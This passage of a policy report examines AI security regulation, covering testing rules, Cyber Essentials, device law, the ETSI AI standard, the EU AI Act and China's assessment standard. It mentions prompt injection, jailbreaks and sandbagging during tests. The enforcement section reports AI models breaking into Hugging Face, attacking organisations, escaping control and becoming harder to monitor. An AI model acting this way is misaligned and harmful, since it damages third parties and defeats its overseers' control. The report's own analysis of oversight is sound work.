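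### What a testing rule must specify

A rule that requires adversarial testing must specify the attackers' skill and budget, the number of attempts, the system version and its tools, the events that trigger a new test, and what counts as failure. Otherwise, a developer could run an old list of attacks once and report that none succeeded.

The budget should cover working time and computing power, and the attackers should know the system's defences. Reflection bought 1,500 hours of testing from two outside companies, but hours alone are not enough, since a few experts may find more in a week than a large group of beginners in a month. The rule should also require both human and automated attackers, since each may find weaknesses that the other misses.

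A rule should require developers to report both the share of attack attempts that succeeded and the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. The limit on attempts per scenario should reflect how many an attacker could make against the product. An attacker can send a mail agent hundreds of messages, while a bank may block a customer's account after a few suspicious requests.

The test must cover the complete product, including its tools and safeguards, as the results for Opus 4.6 in coding and in a graphical interface show. The product's name is not enough to identify what was tested. In *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) repeatedly sent the same request to six OpenAI model names between March and May 2026. Each of the 69,600 answers came with a code that is supposed to identify the configuration behind it. Each name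 produced between 37 and 223 different codes, even if it included a fixed release date. OpenAI does not explain exactly what the code covers, and some changes, such as a different server, may not affect security.

AI systems change so often that a full test after each change would be impractical. A rule could require a short automated test after every update and a full test after a change to the model, its tools or its safeguards. The discovery of a new type of attack should also trigger a test, and every result should have an expiry date. Even small updates can change how a model behaves. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o without changing its name, and the model became noticeably more inclined to flatter its users. OpenAI withdrew the update within four days.

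How a test defines failure can affect the result as much as the attacks do. Reflection counts any attempt to answer a harmful request in conversation as a failure, even if the answer leaves out the dangerous details. Anthropic took a narrower view when a researcher reported a jailbreak of its Fable 5 model. According to SecurityWeek, the company concluded that some of the outputs did not come from Fable 5 and the rest contained only general information that was already public. That conclusion may be correct, but it is Anthropic's assessment of its own product.

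Automated judges do not settle such disputes, because attackers can fool them as they fool other models. A rule should define failure before the test begins and send disputed cases to experts who do not work for the developer. The 2025 competition let participants appeal the automated judge's decisions to human experts at the government institutes.

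## Minimum security standards for organisations, connected devices and AI

A minimum standard, unlike an attack test, lists precautions, such as installing security updates promptly, and assessors can check whether an organisation has taken them. Britain has used such lists for office computing since 2014, for internet-connected household devices since 2018 and for AI since 2025. Each list was voluntary at first. The government made the office computing list a condition of some public contracts, and Parliament turned three items from the household device list into law. The AI list has become a European standard, but no law requires companies to follow it.

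### Cyber Essentials

Cyber Essentials is a British certificate for organisations that take five precautions. They must put firewalls between their networks and the internet, configure devices securely, limit each user's access to what the job requires, protect against malware, and install security updates. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) run the scheme, which is designed to stop common attacks by people using freely available tools. According to DSIT's *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024), the NCSC compares such an attacker to a thief "trying your front door to see if it's unlocked".

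For the basic Cyber Essentials certificate, an organisation fills in a questionnaire about its own security, a board member signs it, and an assessor reviews the answers. For Cyber Essentials Plus, the assessor also tests a sample of the organisation's systems. Both certificates last a year. *Two answers now fail Cyber Essentials outright* (Heaton, 2026) explains that, since April 2026, an organisation fails automatically if it leaves out a second login check on a cloud service that offers one, or takes more than 14 days to install a high-risk update. Before then, an organisation could miss one of these requirements and still pass.

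Large organisations are far more likely to have a Cyber Essentials certificate than small ones. Muncaster (2026), in *Cyber Essentials Has Record Year but Takeup Remains Low*, reports 46,245 basic and 15,185 Plus certificates in the year to June 2026. Nearly three-quarters of the basic certificates were renewals. CyberSmart's *Cyber Essentials Statistics* (2026) estimates that these certificates cover about 52% of large employers, 7.4% of small firms and 1.4% of firms with fewer than ten staff. The scheme therefore does little to raise baseline security among the smallest firms.

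Many organisations join because of pressure from customers. Since 2014, the government has required the certificate for some central contracts, such as those involving personal information. In DSIT's survey, 35% of certified organisations gave this as their main reason for first joining. The certificate also gives buyers some of the information they otherwise lack about a supplier's security, and 61% of certified organisations said they were more likely to choose a certified supplier. Muncaster describes a bill that would go further by giving organisations a legal duty to manage cyber risk in their supply chains.

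### What the five controls stop

The main technical evidence comes from a study that began at Lancaster University. Such, Ciholas and colleagues, in *Basic Cyber Hygiene*, drew a random sample of 200 software and hardware flaws from the 10,488 that a public database had recorded over two years. They then examined the networks of four small or medium-sized companies: a finance firm, a scientific services firm, a web developer and a hotel business. Of the 200 flaws, 137 affected at least one company. Two researchers independently judged whether the five controls would protect against each flaw:

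| Effect of the controls | Flaws | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Full protection | 95 | 69.3% |
| Partial protection | 40 | 29.2% |
| No protection | 2 | 1.5% |

DSIT's evaluation cites this research for the claim that the controls mitigate 99% of flaws that attackers can exploit over the internet. That figure apparently includes both fully and partly covered flaws. But for 38 of the 40 partly covered flaws, the company remained exposed until a manufacturer released an update.

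Such and colleagues made their judgements on paper, without attacking the companies, and assumed that staff applied the controls almost perfectly. They also left out dishonest employees, targeted attacks and phishing, which is one of the main causes of incidents at small companies, according to an industry survey that Muncaster cites. Another approach is to start from real breaches, since criminals use some flaws far more than others. Badva, Das Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Effectiveness of Cyber Essentials Technical Controls*, reconstructed 45 breaches to find the points where a control could have protected the victim.

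### The insurance figure

DSIT's evaluators surveyed 606 organisations that had or used to have a certificate and 516 that had never had one. Of the first group, 82% were confident that the controls protect against common threats. But the organisations that had never had a certificate were about as confident in their own understanding of security, which the evaluators put down to overconfidence. Certified organisations also thought it highly likely that they would have adopted the controls anyway. The evaluators did not measure whether certified organisations suffer fewer successful attacks, because they considered such attacks too rare and organisations too reluctant to report them.

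The NCSC (2022) reported that certified small and medium-sized companies were 60% less likely to make a claim on their cyber insurance. Its 2023 review reported an 80% reduction in claims, and the NCSC (2024) reported a 92% reduction. In a speech published on the UK government website, a minister presented the 92% figure as proof that the scheme works.

The figure does not prove this, because careful companies are more likely to seek a certificate. Suppose certification has no effect, and each year 1% of careful companies and 10% of careless ones make a claim. If 90% of certified companies are careful but only 10% of uncertified ones are, then 1.9% of certified companies will claim, compared with 9.1% of the others. Certified companies would be 79% less likely to claim only because more of them are careful.

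The way companies get their insurance may widen the gap. Cyber Essentials comes with insurance at no extra cost, whereas uncertified companies have to buy a policy, and those that expect trouble may be more likely to buy one. Some certified companies may also forget that they have cover. The 80% figure compares organisations with the same policy, which removes differences in cover but not differences in which organisations take it out.

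Certification probably prevents some claims, since the controls address many common flaws, but these figures don't show how many claims it prevents. The government could find out by offering free certificates to a random half of a group of uncertified companies and comparing later claims across the whole group.

### Connected devices

In 2016, malware called Mirai took over hundreds of thousands of cameras, routers and other devices, largely by trying about 60 common factory-set username and password pairs. Criminals then used the devices to knock websites offline. The devices' owners lost little, so they had little reason to pay more for secure ones.

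The British government published a voluntary code for such products in 2018, with 13 guidelines. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) developed it into a European standard, EN 303 645, in 2020. Parliament then passed the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022, whose security requirements took effect on 29 April 2024. They cover three things:

- Each device must have its own password or let the user set one, so manufacturers can no longer ship a whole product line with the same default.
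- The manufacturer must publish a contact for reporting security flaws.
- The manufacturer must state how long it will provide security updates. The law sets no minimum period.

An inspector can easily check all three by comparing the passwords on two devices and reading the manufacturer's website. Many of the other guidelines need technical testing. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *ETSI’s consumer IoT cybersecurity ‘conformance assessments’*, ETSI has published a test method for the full standard, and manufacturers can use it to apply for labels such as Germany's IT Security Label.

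The best data on manufacturers' behaviour concern vulnerability disclosure policies, which explain how to report a security flaw and what the company will do about it. The consultancy Copper Horse has checked for these policies each year since 2018 for the IoT Security Foundation, an industry body. In the earliest surveys, the share of manufacturers with a policy rose from just under 10% to just over 13%, according to *IoT Security Foundation survey highlights lack of vulnerability reporting*. The share was 21.6% in 2021, according to The Internet of All Things, and about 35.6% in the 2024 survey, according to Rowe's *Consumer IoT product vulnerability disclosure*.

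These figures show no clear jump due to the Act. The share rose by about 12 percentage points in the three years to 2021 and by 14 in the next three, during which Parliament passed the Act and it took effect. The surveys also measure the Act's effect only roughly, because they cover manufacturers worldwide, including some that may not sell in Britain. Other manufacturers may have acted early because they expected regulation.

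In 2025, more than half of manufacturers gave researchers no way to report flaws, according to IoT Insider's *Security in IoT*. The share with a reporting policy was 46.5% in Europe, 45.2% in North America and 34.5% in Asia. Commsrisk reports that the most prominent manufacturers have improved, but warns shoppers to be wary, especially on Amazon. The security baseline depends on the lesser-known brands. Copper Horse predicts that without regulation, most manufacturers may not have full policies until around 2040. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which takes full effect in 2027, should speed up adoption.

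There is little public sign of enforcement in Britain. The regulator, the Office for Product Safety and Standards (OPSS), announced a risk-based approach before the Act took effect, according to Mishcon de Reya's *New connectable products regime* (2024). The two OPSS lists of enforcement actions covering April 2025 to March 2026 have headings for construction products and product safety, but none for device security. OPSS may be settling cases privately, but public penalties would give other manufacturers more reason to comply.

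### The AI code and the European standard

In January 2025, the British government published DSIT's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), which it intended from the start to turn into an international standard. In an earlier consultation, 80% of respondents had supported the plan. ETSI issued its version in April 2025 as a technical specification, TS 104 223. After review by national standards bodies from more than 30 countries, it became a European standard, EN 304 223, in December 2025. The standard keeps the code's 13 principles and nearly all of its wording.

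ETSI assigns most of the duties to three groups. Developers create or adapt an AI model or system. System operators build one into their organisation's infrastructure and keep it running. Data custodians control access to the data the system uses and are responsible for the data's integrity. One company can belong to all three groups.

The 13 principles contain 72 provisions. "Shall" marks a requirement for anyone who claims to follow the standard, and "should" marks a recommendation. This table counts a provision that contains both words as a "shall":

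| Stage | What the principles cover | "Shall" | "Should" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Staff training, secure design, threat assessment, human oversight | 18 | 8 |
| Development | Protecting assets, infrastructure and the supply chain; documentation; testing | 22 | 9 |
| Deployment | Informing and helping users | 4 | 1 |
| Maintenance | Updates and monitoring | 3 | 5 |
| End of life | Disposal of data and models | 2 | 0 |

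Most principles apply to both developers and operators. Data custodians share the duties on training, assets and the supply chain. Developers are mainly responsible for documentation, and operators for informing users.

The standard sets strict requirements for documentation and disclosure. Developers "shall document how they obtained the public training data". They should also record the source and date of each item, so that if a web page is later reported as poisoned, they can check whether it was in their training data. Developers and operators "shall implement and publish a clear and accessible vulnerability disclosure policy", much like the makers of connected devices.

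The testing requirements are weaker. Developers must ensure that the systems they release "have been tested as part of a security assessment process", but four of the six provisions on testing are only recommendations, including the one on independent testers. The standard also recommends, under maintenance, testing again after a major update. It does not specify how many attempts testers should make, how skilled an attacker they should simulate, or what counts as a pass. It is also vague about confidential model weights, requiring only "proportionate protections" for them.

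### A small retailer's customer-service agent

Suppose a retailer with 12 employees builds an agent that reads customers' emails, looks up their orders and issues refunds. It pays another company for access to the underlying model. The retailer is a developer because it builds the agent, an operator because it runs it, and a data custodian because it controls the customer records. These are its main duties under the standard:

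| | Required | Recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Document | Why it needs the agent, and the risks; checks on the model's supplier; an inventory of models, data and connections; plans for incidents and recovery | Changes to the agent's instructions |
| Test | The supplier's model before using it; the complete agent before launch | Independent testing; a new test after each major update |
| Publish or tell customers | How to report a security flaw; how the agent uses customers' data; its limitations; known threats that the developer cannot resolve; planned changes of model | Prohibited uses of the agent |

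The official *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, by Sotiropoulos, advises companies to consider whether a simpler program would do the job with less risk. For example, a retailer whose customers mostly ask where their parcels are may need only a tracking page.

If the retailer goes ahead, it must give the agent only the permissions it needs. The agent could read the order of the customer who wrote in, but no one else's, and send refunds only to the card used for the purchase. The retailer might let it refund up to £50 and leave larger amounts to an employee. The retailer could test whether these limits hold by sending the agent emails with hidden instructions, such as one to reveal another customer's address.

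The retailer does not have to publish the test results, so customers could not use them to compare its agent with a competitor's. The retailer also depends on its supplier to know when to test again. Ristea and Mavroudis found that the configuration behind a model's name can change often. The standard only recommends that developers help operators prepare for changes, for example by offering early access to new versions.

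All this is a lot of work for 12 people. Sotiropoulos suggests cheaper options for small organisations, such as using code reviews as training and discussing new versions of a public list of common AI vulnerabilities. But very few firms of this size have obtained a certificate for even the five controls in Cyber Essentials, so few are likely to adopt a standard with 49 requirements unless a customer or a law requires it.

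### Can a minimum standard deal with prompt injection?

One objection to this approach is that few AI security problems are as simple as default passwords, which a manufacturer can remove completely and an inspector can check for in minutes. Nobody has a complete fix for prompt injection, and adaptive attacks have beaten most published defences. Yet the standard requires developers and operators to ensure that their systems are designed to "withstand adversarial AI attacks". No company can promise to meet that requirement literally, but almost any company can claim to meet a loose reading of it.

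The standard partly acknowledges this, stating that "a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems" even after companies apply controls. If a developer cannot resolve a threat, it must tell the operator, who must tell users. This transparency duty substitutes for a fix and is useful if the warning is specific. The retailer's customers can do little with a notice that AI carries risks, but a company that connects an agent to its payroll can act on a warning that incoming emails may be used to take control of the agent.

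Supporters of minimum standards can also reply that many failures come from ordinary neglect. If an attacker takes over the retailer's agent, the damage depends on what the agent can do. An agent with access to every customer record could leak them all, while one limited to the sender's own order could leak little. The retailer can set this limit in ordinary software outside the model, where a hidden instruction cannot override it and an assessor can check it.

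This is a good reason to regulate permissions, but some agents need broad permissions to be useful. An assistant that reads and replies to a manager's mail can leak it. The standard allows whatever access the product's function requires, so a company can grant broad access by defining the function broadly. Tight permissions also don't stop a jailbreak that gets dangerous instructions out of a chatbot, because the harmful output is the text itself.

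For connected devices, Parliament enacted three of the 13 guidelines, picking ones that were easy to check. As a practical next step, a similar law for AI could require companies to publish a contact for reporting flaws, keep a list of each agent's permissions, log its actions and state how long they will support each version. These rules would limit damage and help investigators trace it, but they would not make a model harder to fool.

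### Adoption and conformity assessment

National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt EN 304 223 and withdraw any conflicting standards. Adoption does not oblige companies to follow the standard. Estonia's version, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists no EU directive or regulation linked to it. ETSI's *A world first* (2026) presents the standard as a way to support the security provisions of the EU's AI Act, but following it does not by itself prove compliance with the Act.

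Conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a product meets a standard, is less developed for AI systems than for connected devices. Sotiropoulos's guide deliberately leaves it to standards bodies. According to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, ETSI's separate specification for it, TS 104 216, was still in development in January 2026. That month, ETSI (2026) announced TS 104 008, a method for automated, continuous assessment of AI systems that covers quality, safety and transparency as well as security.

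## The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act, which the European Union passed in 2024, imposes binding security duties on only two groups, unlike the standard EN 304 223, which is voluntary. From December 2027, makers of high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications, must protect them against attack. Developers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and form the basis of chatbots and agents, have had duties since August 2025, and the strictest of these apply only to the most capable models. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has had the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. By early December it had sent requests for information but announced no fines.

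### High-risk systems

A system is high-risk if the Act lists its use, such as credit scoring or marking exams, or if it is a safety component of a product that EU law already regulates, such as a surgical robot. Article 15 requires these systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. Robustness means coping with errors and faults, and cybersecurity means withstanding people who try to change how the system behaves. The European Commission's *Article 15* page lists attacks that makers must guard against where appropriate, including poisoned training data and inputs designed to make a model produce errors. Prompt injection is not on the list, but the article still covers it because it applies to outsiders who alter a system's outputs by exploiting its vulnerabilities.

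The article does not define an "appropriate" level. It requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks for accuracy, robustness and other relevant metrics, which include cybersecurity only by implication. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in these provisions and in those for general-purpose models. The vagueness also weakens the transparency duty in Article 13, which requires the instructions for a high-risk system to state the level of cybersecurity for which its maker tested it. A bank choosing between two credit-scoring systems could compare those statements only if both makers had tested against similar attacks.

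Most makers of systems on the list of high-risk uses will assess their own compliance. Some biometric systems need assessment by an outside body, and AI inside a regulated product goes through that product's existing assessment procedure, which often involves an outside body too. A harmonised standard is a European standard written at the Commission's request to support a law. A maker that follows one is presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. EN 304 223 is not a harmonised standard.

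Article 15 was due to apply in August 2026, or August 2027 for AI in regulated products. In 2026 the EU amended the Act, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15* page gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The main reason for the delay is that the standards bodies missed the Commission's April 2025 deadline for the harmonised standards. Until December 2027, none of the Act's security requirements apply to a system that screens job applicants or scores borrowers.

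### The Cyber Resilience Act

Another EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, has started to fill part of this gap. It covers hardware and software that connect to a device or network, from baby monitors to office programs. Most of its requirements start on 11 December 2027, but manufacturers have had to report security problems since 11 September 2026, including problems in products sold before then.

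A manufacturer must report when it learns that someone is exploiting a vulnerability in its product or that a severe incident has affected the product's security. It must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix or workaround for a vulnerability, or within a month of the fuller notification for an incident. The reports go through a single platform to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The manufacturer must also tell affected users. In the American data, breach laws seemed to work better when notices also reached an authority that could act on them, as this law has required from the start.

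The Cyber Resilience Act covers a coding assistant that people install on their laptops, but generally not a chatbot that they use only through a website. It is unclear how manufacturers should treat prompt injection under the Act, since nearly every agent is vulnerable to it and no patch removes the weakness. If each successful attack counts as an exploited vulnerability, the response teams could receive many reports about the same flaw.

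A high-risk AI system that is also covered by the Cyber Resilience Act will meet Article 15's cybersecurity requirement if it has the security properties that law demands, its manufacturer handles vulnerabilities as that law requires, and its declaration of conformity shows that it reaches the level of protection in Article 15. The manufacturer must still prove accuracy and robustness separately. This saves companies from proving cybersecurity twice, but it does not settle what "appropriate" means for attacks specific to AI.

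### What developers of general-purpose models must do

Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose models, the companies that put them on the EU market, to keep technical documentation. According to the European Commission's *Article 53* page, this must cover how the provider trained and tested the model and the evaluation results. The provider must give the documentation on request to national authorities or the AI Office, the Commission body that enforces these rules. It must also give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do. The public receives only a summary of the training content. Providers of open-source models are exempt from the documentation requirement unless the model poses systemic risk.

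A model poses systemic risk if it is among the most capable and could do damage on a large scale, for example to public health or security. The Act presumes this when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* page lists four further duties for these models. The provider must:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing;
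- assess and reduce systemic risks;
- report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay";
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

The last duty mainly concerns theft and tampering. The adversarial tests target systemic risks, so they will catch a jailbreak that helps someone build a weapon but need not cover a hidden instruction that makes a shop's agent issue false refunds. Neither of the Act's two regimes covers the small retailer in the earlier example, because its customer-service agent is not high-risk and it did not train a powerful model. The Act only requires the retailer to tell customers that they are dealing with AI. The Act therefore sets minimum security requirements for dangerous uses and powerful models, but none for much of the ordinary market.

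These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Developers have until August 2027 to bring older models into line.

### What the Code of Practice adds

Article 55 does not specify what counts as adequate testing or cybersecurity. The voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which the Commission published in July 2025, provides the details. Its Safety and Security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) applies only to models with systemic risk. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure such models.

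A company that signs the chapter first writes a framework that defines levels of risk, the protections required at each level, and how the company decides whether a risk is acceptable. The company must send the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of adopting the framework. It does a full risk assessment before releasing a model, runs lighter tests at set points during development, and reviews the framework at least every 12 months. Every signatory must examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyber attacks; and harmful manipulation.

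The chapter requires testers to get as much out of the model as the relevant attackers could, and to guard against the model hiding its abilities during the test. It also requires safeguards to withstand jailbreaks. But it specifies neither a number of attempts nor a pass mark, because each company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk.

Signatories must also have qualified outside evaluators test the model, with two exceptions. A company can skip this step if its model is at least as safe as a comparable model that has already been assessed. It can also do so if it searched early for evaluators, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody suitable. In that case, it must allow for the added uncertainty when it judges the risk. The second exception is practical because AI auditors are scarce, but it lets a company that wants to avoid a test decide who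 is qualified. Companies also choose their own evaluators, as polluting factories in Gujarat chose their auditors before the trial there.

For cybersecurity, the company sets a "Security Goal", which states the kinds of attacker its defences should stop. These must include non-state outsiders, insiders, and any other attackers the company expects. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists measures that follow from the goal, such as preventing unauthorised network access and protecting the weights of unreleased models. Companies can use other measures that achieve the same objectives. The chapter does not name foreign intelligence services, so a company could leave them out by arguing that it does not expect them, although its model's abilities might make that hard to justify.

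A model is exempt if it is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. METR (2025) includes this exemption in a sample framework based on the chapter. The exemption makes sense as a rule about theft, since a thief gains little by stealing a model worse than one they could download. But as downloadable models improve, companies will have to protect fewer of their own.

The chapter also turns "without undue delay" into deadlines, which run from the day the company learns that its model was involved:

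| Serious incident | First report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The company then sends an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. Unlike American breach notices, these reports go to the regulator, not to the people affected.

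### Who signed, and what signing does

A developer can show compliance by following the code or, once one exists, a harmonised standard. A developer that does neither must convince the Commission that its own approach is adequate. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published by the European Commission, lists 21 companies that signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. The leading Chinese developers, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, are not on the list.

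Meta refused to sign the code. Euronews (2025) quoted Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, as saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act". Meta must still comply with Article 55 and has to justify its methods individually.

Companies that sign the EU code of practice can expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, according to *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025). The Act requires the Commission to take commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine. However, signing is not a safe harbour, because the chapter states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

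### What the AI Office can demand

The Commission acts through the AI Office and can go through several steps. According to European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the office prefers to begin with technical discussions, which it has held with developers since 2025. If these are not enough, it can:

- request documents and information;
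- demand access to a model and evaluate it, if necessary with the help of outside experts;
- require the developer to reduce a risk;
- restrict sales of the model, or have the developer withdraw or recall it.

The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. For companies with a turnover below €500 million, the maximum is €15 million, so a developer with a turnover of €50 million could in theory be fined 30% of it, although the Act requires fines to be proportionate.

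According to the European Commission's *Article 91* page, each information request must state the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A developer that does not answer gets a second request and can be fined if it ignores that too, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. These penalties matter because most of the AI Office's information comes from the companies.

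The office also has other sources of information. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a secure channel for whistleblowers who work with AI providers, another for companies that build on general-purpose models and suspect their supplier of breaking the rules, and a public complaint form for the AI systems the office supervises. An employee who knows that a company left a failed test out of its report can now tell the office in confidence. The Commission has not published how many reports it has received.

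### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in the EU and had dealt with the office directly. News of the requests came out two days later, and the first accounts differed on who had received them. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported that they went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. Euractiv, which interviewed the technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, reported that more than 30 companies were asked about copyright, and that only some developers of the most advanced models had to answer questions on security.

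These accounts are consistent if the office sent a general request to many companies and added security questions for a few. Mätzler confirms that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions on Article 55. Virkkunen did not name these providers, but said the office left out some developers because it was already in close contact with them.

On security, the Commission asked how developers prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, and how they protect the buildings and equipment it runs on. It also asked how much access outside evaluators get, what developers do with safety recommendations from outsiders, and how they monitor a model's use after release.

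A second set of requests concerned specific incidents. OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face during a test in July, and Anthropic's Claude had attacked three organisations during testing. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that a Commission spokesman, asked about such incidents on 11 September, said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and mentioned recalls as a last resort. By 9 October the Commission had demanded information from both companies, according to *KI-Angriffe* (dpa-AFX, 2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) says the Commission asked how many incidents there were, where the EU was affected, and how the companies had changed their security and risk assessment. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

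*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the European Commission was preparing to open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic in December or January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

It is uncertain whether the Act covers the two companies' incidents. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question in October, and Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported that lawyers disputed the Act's reach. The incidents happened during tests, and the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research or development before they are placed on the market. But Article 55 requires providers to assess risks that may stem from a model's development, and this requirement would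 have little effect if development were wholly exempt. Both companies also accepted in the code that risk assessment covers the period before release.

Whether the exemption applies may depend on which model was involved. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that one of the two OpenAI models was Sol, the company's flagship. If Sol was already on sale in the EU, OpenAI would find it harder to rely on the exemption. The outcome matters for security beyond these two cases because a developer's most capable model, which thieves would want most, is often unreleased.

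### Objections and replies

When the final version of the code came out, Commissioner Virkkunen described it as "co-designed by AI stakeholders" and "aligned with their needs", according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Critics can cite this praise, since a regulator would not normally recommend a rule by saying that it suits the companies it binds. The Commission replies that independent experts wrote the code after hearing from many groups, and that the Commission and the member states' representatives then judged it adequate. Meta's refusal to sign also suggests that the industry did not get everything it wanted. Still, the code lets companies set their own security goals and criteria for acceptable risk, and an independent drafter who did not need companies to sign might have fixed minimum levels for both.

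The missing technical standards are a bigger problem for high-risk systems than for general-purpose models, because the code already covers general-purpose models. Supporters of the postponement argue that without it, companies would have paid to meet undefined requirements and then paid more when the standards arrived. This is a fair reason to delay enforcing the harder parts of Article 15, but a weaker reason to delay enforcing basic precautions such as access controls and timely software updates, which Britain's Cyber Essentials scheme has specified since 2014.

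Smaller firms may find compliance expensive, and the AI Act has concessions for them. The code allows simpler procedures for small and medium-sized developers and may excuse them from some reporting, though few small firms train models above the threshold. The burden is likely to be heavier for small makers of high-risk systems, who must document and test their products with few staff. Relaxing the security requirements for them would be a mistake, because an attacker who manipulates a credit-scoring system does the same damage regardless of its maker's size. Free testing tools and clear standards would reduce the cost of compliance without weakening the requirements.

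The AI Office may also be too small for its task. Stan reported that the unit responsible for evaluating models had 36 people when enforcement began. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, three civil society groups object that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations, and call for the EU to develop the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results. The Commission does have a scientific panel of 60 independent experts and the power to hire outside evaluators, and few companies have systemic-risk models. Thirty-six people can read those companies' filings and question them closely, but it would take far more people to repeat the companies' attack tests on every major release, with skilled attackers and thousands of attempts.

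Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* draws a more hopeful comparison with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission opened proceedings against X, TikTok and others soon after that law's main duties began. It fined nobody in the first year, but platforms that might have treated compliance as a formality began to take it more seriously. Enforcement can also be slow. The Commission opened its case against X in December 2023 and fined it two years later, and a leading AI developer may release several generations of models in that time.

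### Effects on security

Nobody has yet shown that the AI Act has made AI systems harder to attack. The evidence so far is about procedure. Developers have signed the code, written frameworks and answered questions, and Euractiv reported that OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face break-in under the Act. This suggests that the duty to report incidents works, at least for an event the company had also announced publicly, but not how many incidents companies have kept quiet about or failed to notice.

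The summer's incidents do not prove that the Act has failed, either. Both companies had signed the code, and their models still escaped. But the Commission could not yet impose fines when OpenAI's models escaped, and nobody knows how many other incidents the companies' precautions prevented.

The effect of Article 55 will be hard to measure because its duties began to apply throughout the EU on the same day, so there is no unaffected group for comparison.

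The high-risk rules offer a better opportunity because systems on the list of high-risk uses must comply eight months before AI inside regulated products does. During that time, the second group could serve as a comparison for the first. The two groups are quite different, and some companies will prepare early, so researchers would need to run the same kinds of attack on both well before December 2027 to see how their security was already changing.

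## China's security assessment for generative AI services

China requires companies to assess the security of many public generative AI services and to file those services with the internet regulator. The assessment standard sets numerical pass marks, so it is far more specific than the EU's requirement for an "appropriate" level of cybersecurity. But it mostly tests whether a service produces prohibited content in response to a prepared list of questions, so a service that is easy to attack can still pass.

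### From the 2023 measures to a national standard

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which seven central government bodies issued in July 2023, cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. They exclude research and companies' purely internal tools. Under the measures, a provider whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file the service with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator.

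The measures do not specify how to carry out the assessment. TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, addressed this in technical document TC260-003, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, describes it as the benchmark for the assessment in Article 17 of the measures. A revised version, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), took effect as national standard GB/T 45654-2025 on 1 November 2025.

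Only the interim measures are legally binding. The national standard is a recommended one, as the "T" in GB/T indicates. Its main text contains only one of the pass marks for a model's answers, and the rest are in an appendix labelled "for Reference". Companies still have a strong reason to meet them all, because TC260 told providers to assess themselves against its document and submit the report when they file, and the national standard also supports filing. A company that ignored the pass marks would have to convince the regulator in some other way.

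The regulator still has some discretion. Under TC260-003, a company that missed a requirement could explain why and describe how it would comply later. The company could do the assessment itself or hire an outside firm. If it did its own assessment, its legal representative and the managers responsible for the assessment and for legal compliance had to sign the report.

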